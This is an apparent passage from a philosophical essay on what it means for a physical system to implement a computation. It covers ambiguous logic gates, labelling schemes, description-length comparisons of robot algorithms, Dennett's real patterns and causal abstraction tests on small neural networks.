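Suppose the robot's two sensors each send the three-band gate 9 volts when they detect a crate and 1 volt when they don't, and the gate's output goes to the motor that turns the robot. If the motor starts at 6.5 volts, low and middle outputs both leave it off. The robot turns only when both sensors detect a crate, so the gate works as an AND gate. With a motor that starts at 3.5 volts, the robot turns when either sensor detects a crate, so the same gate works as an OR gate. We can tell which function the gate performs without knowing what, if anything, its output voltage represents.

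Fresco and colleagues discuss a natural example. A neuron in the locust's visual system helps the insect escape from approaching objects, and its firing rate peaks when the object's image reaches a certain size on the retina. The neuroscientist Fabrizio Gabbiani and his colleagues asked whether the neuron adds or multiplies two signals, one for the object's angular size and one for its angular velocity. Additive combinations did not fit the firing rates they recorded. Their evidence suggests that the neuron compresses an incoming signal logarithmically in its branches, sums the signals, and roughly exponentiates the result where it produces its output. In the simplest case, where a cell takes the logarithm of both signals, the result is a product:

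> exp(log a + log b) = a × b

The part that sums the signals could count as adding or multiplying when considered alone, but together with what comes before and after it, it contributes to a multiplication.

Shagrir objects that if the surrounding parts also compute, what they compute may be ambiguous in the same way, so appealing to them only raises the same problem again. Fresco and colleagues point out that the problem ends when we reach parts that do not compute, such as the robot's motor. In other cases, they think, we may be able to say only that one part computes one function relative to another part computing another.

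But even a motor does not always determine a single function. We could connect both motors to the same output wire, so that one turns the robot when both sensors detect a crate and the other sounds a horn when at least one does. The gate would then work as AND for the first motor and as OR for the second. Piccinini expects natural mechanisms to use different processes for different tasks, but Fresco and colleagues see no reason why two structures could not use the same neuron for different computations. A motor also leaves the assignment open, since we can still describe the robot's rule with "and" or "or".

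### The structure that both readings share

Another response is that we don't have to choose between AND and OR. According to Shagrir, Dewhurst holds that the gate's nine-row physical table, which lists three types of voltage and how they combine, completely specifies what the gate computes. On this view, AND and OR are uses we can make of the gate, and they may well depend on content, but they are not part of its computational identity. The view has a clear appeal because the table entails both readings but can't be derived from either one alone.

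Dewhurst's version ties computation to particular physical quantities. Fresco and colleagues object that an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one would then compute different functions, as would two electrical gates with different voltage ranges. Coelho Mollo avoids this by replacing the three bands with the letters A, B and C. The table then describes any gate with the same pattern, electrical or hydraulic.

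Shagrir thinks Coelho Mollo's table still distinguishes too much. Suppose a factory makes sensors that all work by computing AND, and a few turn out to have a third voltage band that nobody uses. We would still say that all the sensors perform the same computation. Coelho Mollo accepts the opposite verdict, arguing that a three-band device can do more. But devices always differ in some further detail. If one gate responded slightly differently to 0.5 volts and 2 volts, its table would need a fourth type, and eventually no two devices would compute the same thing. Dewhurst calls this a serious issue and suggests that experts could tell us which differences are relevant to what we want to explain. Shagrir replies that the experts could then ignore the third band and classify the sensors as AND gates, which the structural view was supposed to rule out.

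I find this objection convincing because the same algorithm can explain what different devices do. Saying that a circuit consists of an AND gate and an XOR gate explains why it can add, whether or not it has a third band. Likewise, mergesort can explain why many different laptops sort long lists quickly only because it leaves out most of their differences.

### Accepting both functions

Rescorla (2014), in *A theory of computational implementation*, proposes that a system implements a computational model if and only if the model accurately describes it. The system must reliably move from one computational state to the next as the model's instructions specify. This suggests that the three-band gate implements both AND and OR, because both descriptions are accurate. The theory is attractively simple because it treats a computational model like any other scientific description.

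We can't tell whether "the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1" is accurate until we know which voltages count as 1, so we need a source for that information. Papayannopoulos and colleagues group Rescorla with pragmatists, who hold that scientists' explanatory aims single out the relevant computation. If that is right, a model fits when it describes the device accurately, and our aims determine which voltages count as 1.

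Fresco and colleagues go further and argue that the ambiguity doesn't need to be fixed. They speculate that brains exploit it by using one group of neurons for several tasks, with different neighbouring structures drawing on different computations. But they don't think every interpretation of a device is acceptable. Before we label its states, we need a list of its physical inputs and outputs, and that list is a testable scientific hypothesis.

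Their view that the gate computes both AND and OR doesn't help explain why the robot turned when only one of its sensors detected a crate. They accept this, and they also require the scientist to justify citing one function and not the other, usually by studying the device's surroundings. In practice this is close to what Piccinini recommends, but unlike him, they think the surroundings select one of the functions without stopping the device from computing the other.

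They also sometimes write that it is indeterminate which function a gate computes, and sometimes that a device performs both computations. These descriptions are not equivalent. If the gate performs both, nothing about the gate itself is indeterminate, and we only have to find out which computation matters for a given purpose. I think the second description is better, because both truth tables are correct once we say how to read the voltages.

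### Frege's cards

Curtis-Trudel defines implementation as a relation between a system, a computational model and a labelling scheme. On this definition, the three-band gate implements AND relative to one scheme and OR relative to another, and it makes no sense to ask which it implements without specifying a scheme.

He compares this with counting, using an example from the philosopher Gottlob Frege. If someone hands you a pile of playing cards and asks for its number, you can't answer until you know what to count, because the pile contains fifty-two cards but only one deck. Someone could construct a counterpart of Putnam's argument by counting half-cards, quarter-cards and stranger units until the pile had almost any number. We would not conclude that counting is trivial, because the question of how many cards there are still has only one answer. In the same way, Putnam's rock goes through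 different sequences only under different labellings, and each labelling fixes one sequence.

On this view, several of the rival accounts are compatible. Curtis-Trudel suggests that they recommend different schemes for different purposes. To explain why one chip needs more operations than another to compute the same function, we may want a scheme that follows the causal structure of their basic instructions and ignores what the chips are made of. If we care about which numbers a machine works out for its users, a scheme based on representation may be more useful. Engineers also change schemes deliberately. When a laptop runs a second operating system inside the first, as a virtual machine, they adopt a new scheme to describe what the second system does.

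The comparison with cards is less reassuring for algorithms that seem to compete. Fifty-two cards and one deck are compatible, but a wall-following algorithm and a shortest-route algorithm can lead the robot in different directions. Curtis-Trudel answers that a useful scheme must connect with behaviour we have already described without mentioning any algorithm. If the algorithm's output is "turn left", the scheme should match it to a left turn. Matching it to a right turn may still give a consistent labelling, but it doesn't explain where the robot went. Once we tie the inputs to crates and the outputs to turns, an algorithm that would have sent the robot the other way no longer fits. Algorithms that produce the same path by different internal steps may still fit.

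Someone who asks how many cards are in a pile has already specified what to count, whereas a neuroscientist who asks what a neuron computes still has to find a suitable way to group its states as part of the research. Curtis-Trudel accepts that for natural systems the choice of scheme is an open empirical question, which scientists can investigate partly by comparing how well different schemes predict behaviour. If several schemes fit the evidence, he allows scientists to choose the most familiar or the easiest to work with.

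On Curtis-Trudel's account, which systems compute also depends on the scheme. If a scheme for computers groups states by voltage and a scheme for brains groups them partly by chemistry, brains may not compute relative to the computer scheme, and computers may not compute relative to the brain scheme. Scientists who use different schemes without saying so could misunderstand each other. Curtis-Trudel thinks they can usually avoid this by saying which scheme they mean.

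### Relative or subjective

A claim is relative if its truth depends on something further that we have to specify, and subjective if its truth depends on what someone thinks or wants. The number of cards in a deck is relative to the concept "card", but it is fifty-two whatever anyone thinks or wants. Likewise, once we group the middle band with low and label high as 1, Shagrir's first gate computes AND, and it is false that it computes XOR under that scheme. An explanation that names an algorithm can therefore be relative to a scheme without being subjective. The dispute is about whether anything beyond our interests favours one scheme over another.

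A device's function can also depend to some extent on people and still be objective. According to Shagrir, Coelho Mollo argues that a laptop's function depends on its designers or users, but not on outside observers. If an engineer installed the 6.5-volt motor so that the robot would turn only when both sensors detect a crate, a visitor who calls the gate an OR gate has misunderstood the robot. This argument helps only with machines, not with the locust, which nobody designed.

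Curtis-Trudel stays agnostic about whether some schemes follow divisions that exist in nature and are privileged in that deeper sense. He claims only that scientists and engineers can have good reasons to use a particular scheme in a particular investigation. A realist about computation will want more, since those reasons could all come from the investigators' interests.

Realists can use the locust example in reply. Fresco and colleagues point out that, if neurons do compute, the structures around the locust's neuron could have been using one of its functions for millennia before anyone labelled anything. The robot's motor likewise responds to the difference between 6 volts and 7 volts whether or not we draw a boundary between them. Someone who sides with Curtis-Trudel can answer that this supports a grouping only if we want to know what the gate contributes to the robot's movements. That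 is true, but our interests determine only which question we ask, not its answer.

A realist could also look for a test that doesn't mention purposes. One candidate is the condition that excluded the rock in the sun in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which requires a physical state to be exactly as informative as the computational state it stands for. The XOR reading of the XOR/OR gate fails this test. Low and middle outputs both stand for 0, but a low output occurs only when both inputs are 0, while a middle output could come from two inputs of 0 or two inputs of 1. The OR reading passes, because middle and high outputs both stand for 1 and each is compatible with every combination of inputs except two 0s.

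The test favours OR for the gate on its own, but XOR when we apply it to the complete output of the adding machine, which contains this gate and the AND/OR gate. Read as an adder, the machine outputs 00 as either two low voltages or two middle ones. From either pair we can infer that both inputs were 0, as we can from the label 00. Each of the other sums corresponds to a single pair of voltages, so the adder passes. Read as two OR gates, the machine outputs 11 in several physical ways. From one of them, high and middle, we can infer that both inputs were 1, which we can't infer from the label 11, so the pair of OR gates fails.

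There can therefore be physical reasons, independent of our interests, to favour one grouping of voltages over another, but which grouping they support can depend on where we draw the boundary of the system. However, we can't use a test of this kind to determine which voltage is really the 1, because swapping 0 and 1 changes neither what we can infer from the voltages nor how the motor responds to them.

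## Testing a labelling scheme by prediction, retrodiction and simplicity

We can list everything a single gate does in a table of nine rows, but we can't do this for a robot. So we have to judge a labelling scheme for the robot by how well the resulting algorithm accounts for the behaviour we have already recorded and predicts what the robot does next.

### Why fitting the past proves little

Suppose the robot crosses a floor divided into squares, moving one square north, south, east or west at a time, and we have a record of forty moves. One scheme follows the method Putnam used on the rock. It labels the physical state the robot was in just before each move with the direction of that move. The algorithm is "move in the direction of the current label", and it fits the record perfectly. The battery runs down a little with every move, so no state needs two labels.

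The outputs of this algorithm are actual moves, so the scheme satisfies Curtis-Trudel's requirement that labels connect with behaviour we can describe without mentioning an algorithm. But the same method works for any of the 4⁴⁰ (about 10²⁴) possible sequences of forty moves, so its success is not evidence about this robot. Retrodiction is evidence only if it could have failed. If we decide in advance which sensor voltages count as "obstacle ahead", the wall-following algorithm could fail to yield the recorded moves.

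Curtis-Trudel compares choosing a labelling scheme with fitting a curve to data. Suppose we measure 1.0, 2.1, 2.9 and 4.0 at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4. The line y = x misses two points by 0.1, while a cubic curve, which has four adjustable coefficients, can pass through all four exactly. At x = 6, the line gives 6 and the cubic gives 9.5, and most people would trust the line more. Curtis-Trudel thinks we should likewise prefer schemes that balance simplicity, fit to past behaviour and success in new situations. For any prediction, there is a scheme that makes it come out true, but some schemes predict correctly across a wider range of courses of events than others.

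He gives no formula for this balance and doubts that there is an informative general account of when scientists should prefer one scheme to another. For a record as simple as the robot's, though, we can make the balance exact.

### Counting the bits

The minimum description length principle measures simplicity and fit in the same unit, the bit. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, so n bits can pick out one of 2ⁿ. According to a basic version of the principle in *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, the best hypothesis H for data D is the one with the smallest sum L(H) + L(D|H). The first term is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, and the second is the number needed to state the data with its help. For our purposes, the hypothesis consists of a labelling scheme S and an algorithm A, so the sum has three terms:

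> total = L(S) + L(A|S) + L(D|S, A)

*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) explains such calculations by imagining that Alice and Bob both have the inputs, and Alice has to send Bob the outputs. Here, both have a floor plan and a recording of the robot's sensor voltages, and Alice has to send the robot's forty moves. Each move is one of four directions and takes 2 bits, so a plain list takes 80 bits.

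If the robot mostly follows walls, Alice can send less. The following figures are invented. Her scheme consists of two voltage thresholds, one for the front sensor and one for the side sensor, above which the sensor's state counts as "obstacle". Each threshold has 32 possible settings, so the scheme takes 5 + 5 = 10 bits. The wall-following rule consists of six instructions from a vocabulary of 32, which takes 30 bits. The rule gives the right direction for 38 of the moves, but the wheels slipped on the other two. For each exception, Alice sends its position in the list, which takes log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 bits, and the actual direction, which takes 2:

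> 10 + 30 + 2 × 7.3 = 54.6 bits

This leaves out the few bits Bob needs to know how many exceptions to expect.

The contrived scheme from the start of this section needs no exceptions, and its algorithm might take only one instruction, or 5 bits. But Bob doesn't know the labels, so Alice has to send forty of them at 2 bits each. The 80 bits she would have used to send the data are now part of the scheme, which brings the total to 85.

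A different code could give this path a shorter description, but no code can do that for most paths. There are 2⁸⁰ sequences of forty moves and fewer than 2⁵⁶ messages of up to 55 bits. So under any code Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, fewer than one in 16 million sequences can have a description that short. If the robot's path has one, that is good evidence that the path has some structure.

The sum also limits how finely we should specify the scheme. If each threshold had 1,024 possible settings, the scheme would take 10 more bits. This would be worthwhile if the finer thresholds removed both exceptions, but not if they removed only one. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) describes the same problem for neural networks, where the sender has to round the parameters to some precision, and that precision affects the balance between the two terms.

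### A course on which two rules disagree

A rival rule is that the robot always takes the shortest route to the goal. If the shortest way round every crate on the recorded course happened to be on the left, this rule fits the record as well as the wall-following rule does, with the same scheme and the same two exceptions. If it takes seven instructions instead of six, its total is 59.6 bits, only 5 more than the wall-following rule's. A difference of one instruction is weak grounds for preferring the wall-following rule.

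We therefore build a new course with a long barrier across the robot's path and the goal directly behind it. The robot can clear the barrier by going three squares to the right or nine to the left. It turns left, keeps the barrier on its right, and reaches the goal after thirty moves. The wall-following rule predicts all thirty. The shortest-route rule, reapplied at each square, wrongly predicts a move to the right six times, until the route around the left end is no longer than the route around the right. Recording each error takes log₂ 30 + 2 ≈ 6.9 bits.

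| Description | Bits for the old course | Extra bits for the new course | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain scheme, wall-following rule | 54.6 | 0 | 54.6 |
| Plain scheme, shortest-route rule | 59.6 | 41.4 | 101.0 |
| Plain list of moves | 80 | 60 | 140 |
| Scheme with the path in its labels | 85 | 60 | 145 |

If the robot had turned right at the barrier, the errors would have counted against the wall-following rule instead. The scheme with the path in its labels can't be wrong about the new course, because it has no labels for the new states until we add them.

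The total would be the same if we had recorded the two courses in the opposite order, so a scheme gets no extra credit for predicting moves rather than retrodicting them. Prediction still has a practical advantage, because someone who has seen the record may tailor a scheme to it and underestimate how many bits that took, which can't happen with moves the robot hasn't made yet.

### Real patterns

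The philosopher Daniel Dennett used compression to argue that some descriptions capture something real. *Real Patterns* (1991) is mainly about beliefs, but it begins with six frames of 900 black or white dots. A program printed each frame as ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white to form bars, and added different amounts of random noise to the frames. Listing every dot in a frame takes 900 bits, but describing the bars and listing the exceptions is much shorter if the frame has little noise. By Dennett's definition, data contain a real pattern if they have a description shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone can find it.

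Whether we find a shorter description can depend on the code we use. Two of Dennett's frames have 25% noise. If this means that a quarter of the dots are the wrong colour, listing the 225 exceptions one by one takes about 2,200 bits, far more than the 900 it takes to record each dot separately. But a code designed for that error rate needs only about 0.81 bits per dot, or 730 for the whole frame, so the bars are still a real pattern.

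Dennett argues that naming the frames A to F and sending a single letter does not beat a description of the bars. On his account, the names must belong to a system that covers every possible frame, and with 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames, each name takes 900 bits. The contrived scheme for the robot fails for the same reason, since its labels amount to a proper name for one path.

His most elaborate example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off in steps. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next step, a cell with exactly two keeps its state, and every other cell will be off. Some groups of cells travel across the grid, and one can in principle combine such groups into a general-purpose computer, with about 10¹³ cells, that plays chess. We could predict its next state by applying the rule to every cell. But if we have a scheme that specifies which groups of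 cells stand for which chess moves, we can predict the next state by working out a good move. This takes far less calculation, although the prediction fails if the program plays badly or stray cells damage the machine.

*Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond* (Wallace, 2024) extends the idea to physics. Describing a small box of water atom by atom would take about 6 × 10²⁴ numbers for the positions and velocities. The equations for fluids describe the same water with a few smooth functions and still predict how it flows. Wallace counts the fluid as real because theories that include it explain and predict so much. By this standard, a wall-following algorithm that predicts the robot's path on new courses would also be real, even though its description leaves out voltages and wheels.

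Dennett doesn't think there is always one best pattern. He imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and expects few, and both can get rich. Two interpreters of the same person could also predict equally well overall but disagree about important cases, each treating their own failures as noise. Dennett sees no deeper fact that would make one of them right. Similarly, two people can agree on everything a device will do but describe it as different Turing machines, a standard mathematical model of a computer, because they disagree about which of its actions are errors. Dennett thinks the question of which machine it really is has no answer.

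For the robot, this would mean two rules with the same total but exceptions at different moves. Dennett's verdict is plausible if the forty moves are all the data there could be. But a claim about an algorithm is also a claim about intermediate states, so we can add internal recordings to the data and compare the totals again. In the sorting example, a record of the laptop's memory at every step distinguishes selection sort from mergesort even though their outputs are identical. The totals may still be equal with the recordings included, but we shouldn't assume that they will be.

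McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, rejects the attempt to separate real patterns from spurious ones. He points out that any series of numbers is the sum of any pattern we like and a remainder. How well a pattern compresses the data depends on this remainder, which may have nothing to do with the pattern's cause. For example, oil on the floor could make the robot's wheels slip so often that another rule gives a shorter description, even though the robot's program hasn't changed. McAllister concludes that every pattern in the data is evidence of something in the world.

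The oil example shows that one record can mislead us. But if we clean the floor or run the robot on several floors, a rule that describes only the effects of oil will do badly. McAllister would reply that a pattern is no less real for fitting new data less well, and that we have only learned how noisy it is. Even if he is right, someone who wants to explain the robot's turns needs to know how noisy the pattern is. A rule that gets six moves in thirty wrong explains the path poorly, whether or not the pattern is real. Comparing totals also doesn't require the arbitrary noise threshold that he objects to.

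### Reflexes and goals

*Agents and Devices* applies a similar comparison to two kinds of explanation. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) call a system a device if we describe it by how it responds to its inputs, and an agent if we describe it by the goal it pursues. Their observer sees only inputs x and actions y. It starts with equal probabilities for the two kinds of description and updates them by Bayes' rule:

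> P(agent | y, x) = M_g(y|x) / (M_d(y|x) + M_g(y|x))

M_d(y|x) is the average probability of the observed actions under the device descriptions, weighted by each description's prior probability. M_g(y|x) is the corresponding average for the agent descriptions.

This is closely related to counting bits. If a hypothesis gives the data probability P, an ideal code needs −log₂ P bits for the data, so the description with the shorter code is the more probable one here. A code that is 10 bits shorter corresponds to odds of about a thousand to one.

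Orseau and colleagues tested the formula on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses its move from its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which gives 24 possible situations and about 10¹⁴ possible devices. The first time a situation occurs, the device model gives each of the four moves a probability of 1/4. If the triangle makes the same move every time, the probability of that move rises to 2/5, then 3/6, then 4/7. An agent's goal is one of the balloons. It errs at some fixed rate and otherwise takes a best move towards the balloon, and the agent model averages over all possible error rates.

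They moved the triangle along six paths. The paper reports the results in natural logarithms, which the following table converts to bits:

| What the triangle did | Bits as a device | Bits as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Took a roundabout route to the blue balloon | 121 | 104 |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 29 | 66 |
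| Changed its goal on the way | 93 | 44 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

The roundabout route took 66 steps where 36 would have been enough, but the triangle still came out as an agent because the blue balloon was hard to reach. The triangle that turned at walls came out clearly as a device. Orseau and colleagues note that the temptation to say it wants to avoid walls fades once one has the simple rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right".

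The formula classified the random path as a device with probability 0.92. But a plain list of the hundred moves takes 200 bits, fewer than either description, so neither captures a pattern. The formula only compares the two kinds of description it includes, so we have to check separately whether the better one captures a pattern.

The path with a change of goal shows a similar limitation. The 44 bits in the table come from a model that allows an agent to switch balloons. Without that option, the agent description of the same path takes 133 bits, which is longer than the device description.

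These results concern behaviour, so they can't show how a system chooses its moves internally. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, a neural network that plays Go well without searching through future moves. Its description as a mechanism is a huge list of seemingly arbitrary weights, which is much longer than "it wants to win at the game of go". The short description predicts its play, but that doesn't mean the network contains a planning algorithm. The description length of the agent model also includes no bits for the procedure that works out the best move. In a language where we had to spell that procedure out, descriptions of agents would be longer.

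### Simplicity depends on the language

Similarly, the robot's shortest-route rule took only seven instructions because we assumed a vocabulary in which finding a shortest route is a basic operation. In a vocabulary of simple arithmetic and comparisons, we would have had to write out a search procedure. If the choice of vocabulary determines which rule is simpler, the test may seem to bring back the arbitrariness it was meant to remove.

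The invariance theorem limits how much the language matters. Let K_U(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x in a programming language U. This length is called the Kolmogorov complexity of x. If U and V are both universal, meaning that one can write any program in either of them, there is a constant c such that

> |K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x.

This is because putting an interpreter for U, written in V, in front of the shortest program for x in U gives a program for x in V. The new program is longer only by the length of the interpreter. The same works in the other direction, so c is the length of the longer of the two interpreters. Millhouse (2018), in *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations*, likewise describes the constant as the length of a standard description of the original machine. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* gives a similar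 result for sums like ours, that the shortest totals under any two universal two-part codes differ by at most a constant.

The constant doesn't depend on x, so it matters less as the data grow, but it can be large compared with a short record. Suppose each interpreter takes 500 bits, roughly sixty characters of text. Changing the language could then add 500 bits to the leading rule's total and remove 500 from the other's, which would reverse any lead of less than 1,000 bits. The wall-following rule led by 5 bits after the first course and by about 46 after the second. At 41.4 bits per course, it would take 25 courses like the second before the theorem guaranteed the same result in both languages. The theorem doesn't rule out earlier agreement, and in practice two sensible languages may rank the rules the same way much sooner.

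Orseau and colleagues write that the observer's prior bias quickly vanishes as the trajectory gets longer. They argue that an observer who averages over all computable devices never needs more than ℓ extra bits to encode the actions of a device with an ℓ-bit description, however many actions there are. This is a strong result for long trajectories, but the 25 steps of the triangle's circles take only 50 bits to write as a plain list, and ℓ could easily be larger than that. They also say that the probability is subjective and takes the observer's biases and background knowledge into account.

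A puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman shows how judgements of simplicity depend on language. Call a thing "grue" if someone examined it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody examined it before that date and it is blue. Every green emerald examined before the date is also grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence up to then equally well, but they disagree about emeralds first examined later. "Grue" seems more complicated than "green" to English speakers because its definition mentions a date. But someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen", which is defined the same way with the colours swapped, would have to mention the date to define "green", as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise.

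We can do the same to the robot. Let "reft" mean left on the first course and right on all later ones. The rule "turn reft at an obstacle" fits the first course as well as "turn left at an obstacle". The "reft" rule is a few bits longer than the "left" rule in English, because we have to explain the switch from left to right, but it is shorter in a language that has a word for "reft" and none for "left".

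The second course refutes the "reft" rule, but we could have defined a word whose meaning changes after the second course, or after the hundredth. New data eliminate only the rivals whose meaning has already changed. Longer records help because they eliminate a larger share of the rivals, and because most later dates take more bits to state in a fixed language. But records by themselves can never rule out a change that comes after they end, so we also need to prefer some vocabularies to others before we see the data.

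Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, doubts that simplicity itself leads to good predictions. He argues that simplicity is a property of a description's form, while success on new cases depends on function, and that any correlation between the two depends on interpretation. He accepts that they are correlated in practice, but argues that in theory they might not be. This is a good reason not to give too much weight to a lead of a few bits. It is a weaker objection to the comparison after the second course, where most of the lead came from wrong predictions rather than the length of the rules.

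The safest procedure is to agree on the language before collecting the record, repeat the comparison in several languages that people already use for other purposes, and trust the result only if it is the same in all of them. Fixing the language in advance matters most, because someone who designs it after the robot has moved can give the whole path a one-bit name, and the counting argument against short descriptions then no longer applies.

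### Schemes that do the algorithm's work

Even in a fixed language, a scheme can hide more than a list of moves. Instead of labelling forty states one by one, we could define a state's label as "the direction a wall-follower would go next". The algorithm is again "move in the direction of the current label", but the scheme now contains the entire wall-following rule and works on new courses too. Its total is only slightly higher than the plain description's, because the 30 bits have moved from the algorithm to the scheme.

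*Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) identifies a related problem with minimising the sum of two parts. We can always reach the minimum with a hypothesis that allows only the data we observed, because such a hypothesis can include all the exceptions. We want a description whose total length is close to the minimum and whose first part, the hypothesis, is simple. For the robot, this is a reason to keep the wheel slips out of the rule, even though including them would take about the same number of bits.

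Millhouse (2019), in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, requires a map from physical states to states of an abstract machine, and another from the machine's inputs to interventions on the physical system. Under these maps, claims about what the machine would do must translate into true claims about the system. Among interpretations that meet this condition, he prefers the one whose maps have the lowest Kolmogorov complexity. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) similarly counts a physical system as a good instance of a pattern if a short program can compute the interpretation. On either proposal, a scheme of two thresholds is better than one that has to compute where a wall-follower would go.

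Counting the total bits still helps with schemes whose algorithm doesn't improve predictions of the data. We can already predict the pointer's position on Mallah's weighing scale from the sum of the weights. If someone labels the positions "prime" or "not prime", adding a primality test takes more bits and doesn't improve any prediction about the scale. Similarly, including a copy of Wordstar in the labels for Searle's wall wouldn't shorten a description of how its molecules move. This method works only if the data are physical measurements. If we recorded the labels as data, the primality test would seem to predict them perfectly.

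A preference for simple maps is a problem when computers move data around while a program runs, because the map from hardware to algorithm may be complicated even when the laptop certainly runs mergesort. Joslin raised such cases against accounts based on mappings, and Millhouse replies that Joslin overstates how complicated the maps are. A further reply is that the operating system moves the data by fixed rules. A scheme that includes those rules is long, but we have to state it only once for all the programs the laptop runs, so it adds little length per program.

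Trained neural networks don't come with such rules, and a scheme that recovers a value spread over hundreds of units may need a separate number for each unit. A long scheme may then be the only way to find an algorithm the network really implements, or the algorithm may be in the scheme rather than the network.

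## Causal abstraction and the proof that unrestricted maps fit any algorithm

Besides comparing the lengths of rival schemes, researchers can set any activation in a neural network to any value and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Causal abstraction makes this check part of the definition of implementation, so its standard is much stricter than the one Putnam's rock met. But if the labelling can re-express the activations in any way, nearly every algorithm for the network's task meets the stricter standard too.

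### Intervening on the network and on the algorithm

The theory treats the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model has variables and, for each variable, a mechanism that determines its value from the values of other variables. In a network, the variables are the inputs and activations, and the weights determine the mechanisms. In a wall-following algorithm, one variable might be "obstacle ahead", which helps determine the value of another, "next move". To run a model M, we work through the mechanisms in order until every variable has a value. Run(M) is the complete list of these values.

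A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. Let L be the network, or low-level model, and Lᵢ the same network after intervention i. Let H be the algorithm, or high-level model. Geiger and colleagues call a pair of functions (τ, ω) an exact transformation if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

> τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

The function τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, as the map f did in the simple mapping account. The function ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. If we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result with τ, we must get the same values as if we translate the intervention with ω and run the altered algorithm. But *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) counts an algorithm as a faithful interpretation of a circuit if their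 outputs differ by less than a chosen tolerance.

Exact transformation is very general, and researchers usually require τ to be built from separate parts. For each variable X of the algorithm, they choose a set of the network's variables, Π_X, and a function π_X that maps their values to a value of X. The sets can't overlap, but some of the network's variables may belong to none of them. If the resulting τ and ω satisfy the equation, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network. Giving each variable its own set is close to Chalmers's requirement that each component of an algorithm have its own physical region. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) treats many published definitions, including ones with non-overlapping sets, as special cases of a single notion.

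### A network that compares two pairs

The small network from the first section, which decides whether two pairs of inputs stand in the same relation, meets this definition. The algorithm has inputs A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1, and three further variables:

> B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0
>
> B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, otherwise 0
>
> R = 1 if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0

In the network's first hidden layer, h₁ and h₂ compare the first pair, as described earlier, and h₃ and h₄ compare the second pair in the same way. The second hidden layer and the output y are

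> q₁ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)
>
> q₂ = max(0, h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)
>
> q₃ = h₁ + h₂
>
> q₄ = h₃ + h₄
>
> y = max(0, q₁ + q₂ − 0.99q₃ − 0.99q₄).

We read y = 0 as R = 1 ("yes") and any positive y as R = 0 ("no"). The sum h₁ + h₂ is 0 if the first pair is equal and 1 if it is unequal, and h₃ + h₄ does the same for the second pair. If only one pair is unequal, y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. If both pairs are unequal, the sum is −1.98, which the last step turns into 0. The minus signs are needed because with positive weights two unequal pairs would give 1.98, and the answer would be "no".

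To match the algorithm to the network, we let h₁ and h₂ together stand for B₁, with the value 1 if they are equal and 0 if they aren't. The units h₃ and h₄ stand for B₂ in the same way, and the second hidden layer stands for nothing. We can test this with an interchange intervention, which replaces some activations on one input, the base, with those from another input, the source. Here the base is (1, 1, 0, 1) and the source is (1, 0, 0, 1):

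| Run | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | q₁ to q₄ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no |
| Source | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | yes |
| Base with h₁, h₂ from the source | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | yes |

On the base, the algorithm has B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0, so R = 0. On the source, B₁ is 0. If we set B₁ to 0 while running the algorithm on the base, B₁ and B₂ are both 0, so R becomes 1. The network's answer changes in the same way.

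A single swap proves little, but the first hidden layer can be in only nine states on these inputs, so we can check every swap. The output depends only on whether each pair is equal, and every swap gives the output the algorithm predicts. A wrong labelling, such as the claim that h₁ alone stands for B₁, fails this test. With 16 possible bases and 16 possible sources, swapping only h₁ gives the predicted output in 176 of 256 cases. The interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps with the predicted output, is 69%, compared with 100% for h₁ and h₂ together.

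Even the correct labelling fails for some activations. Suppose we set h₁ and h₂ both to 1, which no input does. Under the rule "equal activations mean an equal pair", B₁ is 1, but the later layers receive a sum of 2 and respond as if the pair were unequal. The function for B₁ must therefore leave out such states. Geiger and colleagues' definition allows partial functions and guarantees only that they cover values the network can reach from actual inputs.

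### The same system in different variables

Trained networks rarely have such tidy groups of units. Geiger and colleagues report that researchers found no constructive abstraction of a network trained on the equality task until they rotated the activations of a layer. For example, if two units have activations a and b, and later layers respond to the sum a + b, neither unit alone represents the relevant variable. If we rotate the plane of activations by 45 degrees, one new axis measures the sum and the other measures the difference, so we can change the sum without changing the difference.

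A change of variables like this is a translation, provided that we can recover the old values from the new ones. Geiger and colleagues show with another circuit how far translation can go. It has the same four inputs, but its inner variables are

> D₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0
>
> D₂ = 1 if both pairs stand in the same relation, otherwise 0

and its output R simply copies D₂. The mechanism for D₂ works out the whole answer from the four inputs in one step. D₁ has no effect on anything, so setting it to a different value never changes the output.

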